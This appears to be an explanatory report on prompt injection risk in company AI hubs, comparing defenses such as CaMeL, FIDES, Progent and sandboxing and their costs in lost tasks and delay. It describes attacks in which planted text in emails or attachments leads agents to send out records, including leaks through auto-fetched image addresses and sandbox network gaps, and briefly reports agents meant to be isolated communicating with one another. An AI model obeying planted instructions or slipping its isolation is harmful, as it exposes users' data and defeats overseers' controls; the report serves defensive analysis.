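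The formula errs the other way and underestimates the risk when a determined attacker has a copy of the product and can learn from failed attempts. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have risen to about 26 percent within 320 attempts, but the measured figure was 34 percent.

A hijacking also does not always lead to a loss. The employee whose question brought in the text may have access to nothing valuable, or the hub may have no way to send data out. If one hijacking in 50 leads to a theft, the 84 percent in the second row becomes about 3.6 percent. Companies can themselves reduce the share of hijackings that lead to theft, and this may be easier than reducing the model's failure rate.

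The formula also treats companies separately, but planted text that works on one company's hub is likely to work on every other copy of the product until the vendor fixes the flaw, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak and Google did with GeminiJack.

### Reduced or removed

Optimists expect better models, filters and constant testing to make the remaining risk small enough to accept. Hub makers work on this basis. Google, for example, says specialist teams continuously look for new attacks on its Workspace products so that defenses are ready before criminals use them. Recent scores support this view, since attacks that beat every leading model in March 2026 now rarely work on the best ones.

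Attackers may also struggle to get a strong enough model. When Kurakin and colleagues used the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 4 Argon, it held out in about 97 to 100 percent of scenarios after 150 attempts. The only attacker that made much progress was Argon itself. A company with a leading model in its hub may therefore be fairly safe from criminals who rely on free models, as long as those models stay well behind and the vendors of the strongest models notice when people use them for attacks.

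David C thinks the risk can be reduced but probably never removed. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. An ordinary confused deputy is a program with a mistake that somebody can correct, whereas a model can be confused because of how it works. He advises companies to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had been built without protection.

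The vendors mostly agree that the risk will not reach zero. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is completely immune and that its goal is to make attacks harder and costlier. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. The disagreement is about how much risk will remain and whether companies should connect their most sensitive systems in the meantime.

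The architecture of these models means nobody can guarantee their behavior, but it doesn't follow that the failure rate must stay high. Employees have no firm line between data and instructions either. They fall for fraudulent emails, and companies still let them read mail. But a company's employees don't all fall for the same email at once, and few of them can search six systems before having second thoughts, so a failure rate that is acceptable in a person can be too high in a hub.

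Past scores also give reason for caution, because defenses that seemed close to perfect in 2025 failed once attackers adapted to them. By November 2026, a stronger attacker had again found weaknesses in models that had nearly cleared the older tests. Improvements in models help attackers too. When Gemini 4 Argon replaced Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker, the average share of scenarios in which the target resisted fell from 42 percent to 23 percent across seven target models. So far, the data support the claim that the problem is much reduced in the best models, but not that it is solved.

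If the model can't be fully trusted, the remaining protection has to come from the system around it. Brodt and colleagues assessed 21 kinds of defense and classed only two as outright prevention. One keeps untrusted text away from the model that issues commands, as in the split-access designs described earlier, and the other runs an agent's actions in a sealed environment. They rated both as seriously restricting what a system can do.

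David C recommends a rule that Willison worked out with another developer, Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing someone's text should have no more access than that person has. At the example company, a hub that has just read a customer's email could then open only what the customer may see. This would keep a planted instruction from exposing anything else, but it would also keep the hub from comparing the email with the customer's record, as the sales representative had asked.

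## What splitting access costs and whether the divisions hold

Every design that splits access prevents some ordinary work, as David C's rule does. Most measurements of this loss come from AgentDojo, a test in which an agent does 97 everyday tasks with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tools. Researchers plant instructions in the text the agent reads and count how often it follows them.

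### Tasks lost and attacks stopped

CaMeL, whose planning model writes a whole program before the agent reads any outside text, completed 77 percent of the tasks in its designers' own test. An undefended agent completed 84 percent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). Others who ran CaMeL got lower completion rates. *ToolFence* (2026) reports 43 percent, compared with 66 percent for an undefended agent on the same model, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 29 of 97 tasks. No planted instruction in AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL in either of these two tests.

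Both of those works propose rival designs, which did better in their own tests. The test setup may also explain some of the gap. CaMeL's planning model has to know what a tool's output will look like before it sees any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added this information to every tool's description, as CaMeL's designers had. Leaving it out makes CaMeL look worse than it is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against attacks that adapt, and found that CaMeL protected best overall but caused the largest loss of ordinary work on four of five models.

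FIDES, which labels data and lets its planning model work step by step, shows a similar pattern. With GPT-4o, a model more than two years old, it completed an average of 50 percent of tasks across AgentDojo's four settings, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. No real attack succeeded against FIDES. Costa and colleagues report an eight-point gain over a plain agent under the same security checks, which completed 42 percent.

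Both designs isolate the model that chooses the actions and check where data came from. To see what the data checks add, *SPA* (2026) tested a similar planner without them, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) did the same with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks.

| Design and model | Tasks done, checks off | Tasks done, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
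| SPA | 53% | 29% | 0.4% | 0% |
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 37.5% | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 37.5% | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the checks reduced ordinary work by 24 to 33 points and stopped very few attacks. But AgentDojo's attacks make the checks look less useful than they are. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attacker needs a tool that the program for the user's task never calls, so writing the program first is enough to stop the attack. An attacker who knew the design would instead change a value in the program, which the checks are meant to stop.

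The performance lost to each protection also changes differently as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without data checks lost an average of 21.6 points across five models on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, but 13.4 points on the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models write better programs, but they don't help when the rules forbid the task, which may be why GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 both stopped at 37.5 percent. Costa and colleagues found that most of FIDES's failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

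Different rules can recover some of this work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested FIDES's rules and its own, which are based on where each piece of data came from, on the same enforcement software. The agent completed 33 percent of tasks under FIDES's rules and 62.5 percent under the paper's rules, and fewer than 1 percent of attacks succeeded under either.

Splitting access by department alone has almost no effect on task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator, without CaMeL, and average task completion went from 71.0 to 71.7 percent. But planted instructions still succeeded in 36 percent of attempts on GPT-4.1, 25 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 percent on Fable 5. None succeeded on GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might. Running CaMeL inside each agent cut the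 average attack success rate across five models from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, and adding separate channels for instructions and data cut it to zero.

### Computing cost and delay

AI suppliers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. On the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL read 2.82 times as much text as an undefended agent and wrote 2.73 times as much, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a design based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the text an undefended agent used. A design based on FIDES, which sends the whole history back to its planning model at every step, added 29.6 times.

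Delay may matter more than price. *ToolFence* measured a delay of 81.7 seconds for CaMeL, compared with 6.31 seconds for an undefended agent. Employees who wait over a minute for each answer may well go back to personal chatbots.

### What the test tasks leave out

AgentDojo's tasks are simpler than much of the work people want hubs for. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 1.38 applications per task and found that only 6 of the 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan. The test also contains few legitimate instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first, so a defense can score well by ignoring all instructions from outsiders.

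Li and colleagues wrote 60 longer tasks that average 3.17 applications and all require a change of plan. An undefended GPT-4o completed 53 percent of them. CaMeL stopped every attack, but this means little because it completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. These results don't show that CaMeL would be useless in an office, because Li and colleagues chose only tasks of the kind it can't plan for and told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation.

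Progent, a simpler guard that checks each action against written rules, also did much worse on the harder test. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that on AgentDojo, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent and lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by only three points. On the longer tasks, it lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 53 percent to about 7. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions when there were more tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful.

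How much a company loses by splitting access depends on what its employees ask for. In Costa and colleagues' classification, the right next step depends on the content of the retrieved text in 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks but in over 40 percent of its banking and Slack tasks. A hub that mostly looks things up resembles the office tasks, so a company using one would lose far less than a company whose hub handles invoices and requests, which resembles the banking and Slack tasks.

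The tests also make labeling look easier than it is. AgentDojo doesn't label data as trusted or untrusted, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the test's attacks used it. A company doesn't know in advance where attackers will write, so it would have to guess how to label its mail, files and customer records, then keep the labels current.

### Work that needs several compartments

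Suppose the example company's operations director has to tell a customer whether a delayed feature will be ready by March. The customer's email identifies the feature, the code system shows how much of it is unfinished, and the personnel records show that the engineer writing it goes on parental leave in January. The director is allowed to open all three, so a hub could work out from one question that the feature will be late. With one agent per department, each agent has only part of this information, so none can predict the delay.

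The director can ask the three agents in turn and combine the answers. This keeps the compartments closed, but the director has to think to check the personnel records, a connection the hub would have made unprompted. The approach also fails if the director pastes the mail agent's summary into a question for the code agent, which then receives any planted line in the summary as the director's own words. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same failure between agents.

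A filter could instead pass an answer in a fixed form. The personnel agent might reply only yes or no when asked whether an engineer is available through March. That reply can't contain an instruction, and it doesn't give the reason for any absence. But each yes or no can halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 replies can single out one value among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which is enough to find any salary under a million dollars to the nearest dollar. The company would have to limit the number of questions too, and somebody would have to foresee that the question about availability was worth allowing.

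The last option is to relax the division for a single task. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an agent that may decide, before it reads any outside text, that a particular outside value is acceptable for a particular use. With Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks when it could make such decisions and 62.5 percent when it could not. Across three models, the agent resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had rewritten the file, so no check on the data's origin could distinguish the attack from the task.

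*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent that asks the user for approval whenever an action would break a rule about where data may go. The researchers built 28 linked websites and 56 tasks, 22 of which require carrying data from one site to another. The agent completed 67 to 86 percent of the tasks, depending on the model. No attack succeeded, even though the researchers let the attacker control everything a model produced after it had read untrusted text. The design requires trusted websites to label the parts of their pages, and it roughly doubled the cost of a task.

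The wall gives no protection while it is open. If planted text steers the director's session then, the attacker can reach everything the director can reach in the three compartments, as with a single hub.

### Where concentration comes back

Some components, such as the orchestrator, still serve every compartment after a company splits its hub. If the agents fulfill every request from the orchestrator, an intruder who controls it gains as much access as a full hub would give. If each agent checks the permissions of the employee who made the request, the intruder can use only the access of employees whose sessions pass through the orchestrator. Each request also leaves a record with the agent that received it, which gives the company a chance to notice the intrusion.

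An orchestrator can be dangerous even when no attacker controls it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents pass each other ordinary messages and at least one tool returns untrusted text, some request from a legitimate user will let that text direct an agent. Their proof assumes that users can ask for any sequence of actions the tools allow. Sooner or later a user will make a request that sends one tool's result to another agent, such as "summarize this and send it to Julie."

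An attacker can do more damage by compromising the login system than by compromising the hub. As the SolarWinds attackers showed, whoever can forge sign-ins can open any employee's mail and files, including those in systems the hub was never connected to. Splitting the hub does not protect against forged sign-ins.

How much an intruder gains by taking over the shared gateway depends on where the company keeps its access tokens. If the gateway holds the tokens and adds them to each request, the intruder gets the same access as from taking over a full hub. If the agents hold their own tokens and the gateway only checks requests, the intruder can read the traffic and switch off the rules, but has to steer an agent to get anything more. The second arrangement is safer, but the company must guard tokens in four places.

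A model supplier shared by all four agents receives the text of every question and every passage the agents retrieve. An intruder there would see what employees are working on but not the old files that nobody asks about. The intruder might also be able to change how all four agents behave, within the limits of each agent's account. Costa and colleagues and Zverev and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy, so the zero attack rates for FIDES and the browser agent don't cover this case. Using a different supplier for each agent would limit an intruder to one agent, but it would send company data to more outsiders.

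The company depends on the login system and the supplier whether or not it splits its hub, so splitting can't remove the risk they add. In the earlier invented figures, the chance of losing everything in a year was 2 percent with a hub and 0.5 percent with a split system whose orchestrator could fail. If the login system and the supplier each add 0.5 percentage points, the totals rise to about 3 percent for the hub and 1.5 percent for the split system. Splitting then halves the chance of total loss instead of cutting it to a quarter.

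### How the walls leak

The best-documented leaks involve OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, browse the web, and read and send messages. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which a developer uses OpenClaw to answer support emails for a booking service. A malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment, telling the assistant to send out other customers' records. The obvious defense is to run the assistant's commands in a *sandbox*, a sealed environment, with no network access.

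Cutting network access stopped commands that upload data directly, but data could still leave in two ways. The email tool ran outside the sandbox. The assistant also replied through the chat app Telegram, which automatically fetches images, so an image address in a reply could leak records, as in EchoLeak. Van hamme and colleagues rated the risk at 9, the top of their scale, both with and without the sandbox. Their rating fell to 3 only after they added a list of approved email recipients and a filter that removes such addresses from replies. The ratings are expert judgments, not results of live attacks, but anyone can check the reasoning against OpenClaw's design.

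The sandbox was also less isolated than it looked. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), OpenClaw accepted any network setting it received, including one that joined the sandbox to the host computer's own network. The isolation came from the default settings of Docker, the software that runs the sandbox, and OpenClaw did not enforce it. The fix took 691 new lines of code.

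CaMeL's divisions have also had gaps. In its original software, a value determined by untrusted data could keep its trusted label. In another case, researchers switched off the data checks and asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program with a step ready for every tool, so a planted line in the file could select any of them. This satisfied the rule, which required only that the program not change after the agent read the file. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated.

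Many designs rely on a person to approve exceptions, and Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of these requests. Suppose each of the example company's 300 employees sees eight requests a day, and five of the company's 2,400 daily requests come from planted text. Each employee then sees a hostile request about once every 60 working days, after approving about 480 harmless ones, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. Approval works better when the software asks rarely and shows exactly what information will be sent and where.

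### What official guidance asks for

Van hamme and colleagues complain that official and industry guidance, including the profile of generative-AI risks from NIST, the US government's standards institute, mostly describes types of danger without telling a company how they apply to its own system. To fill the gap, they adapt NIST's general guide to risk assessment so that it starts from the harm. The example company would begin with information it must protect, such as the lowest price its sales director would accept. It would then list every component that can read the price and every route by which text can leave.

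The same method shows when a simple limit is enough. In the OpenClaw case, the assistant might damage the booking records by mistake, with no attacker involved. Giving it a read-only database account cut that risk from 6 to 3 without any change to the model.

The rule from David C of Britain's NCSC is stricter. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey found that many organizations have yet to take even the simpler step of giving agents separate accounts. If an organization runs all its agents on one shared account, their access isn't divided at all.
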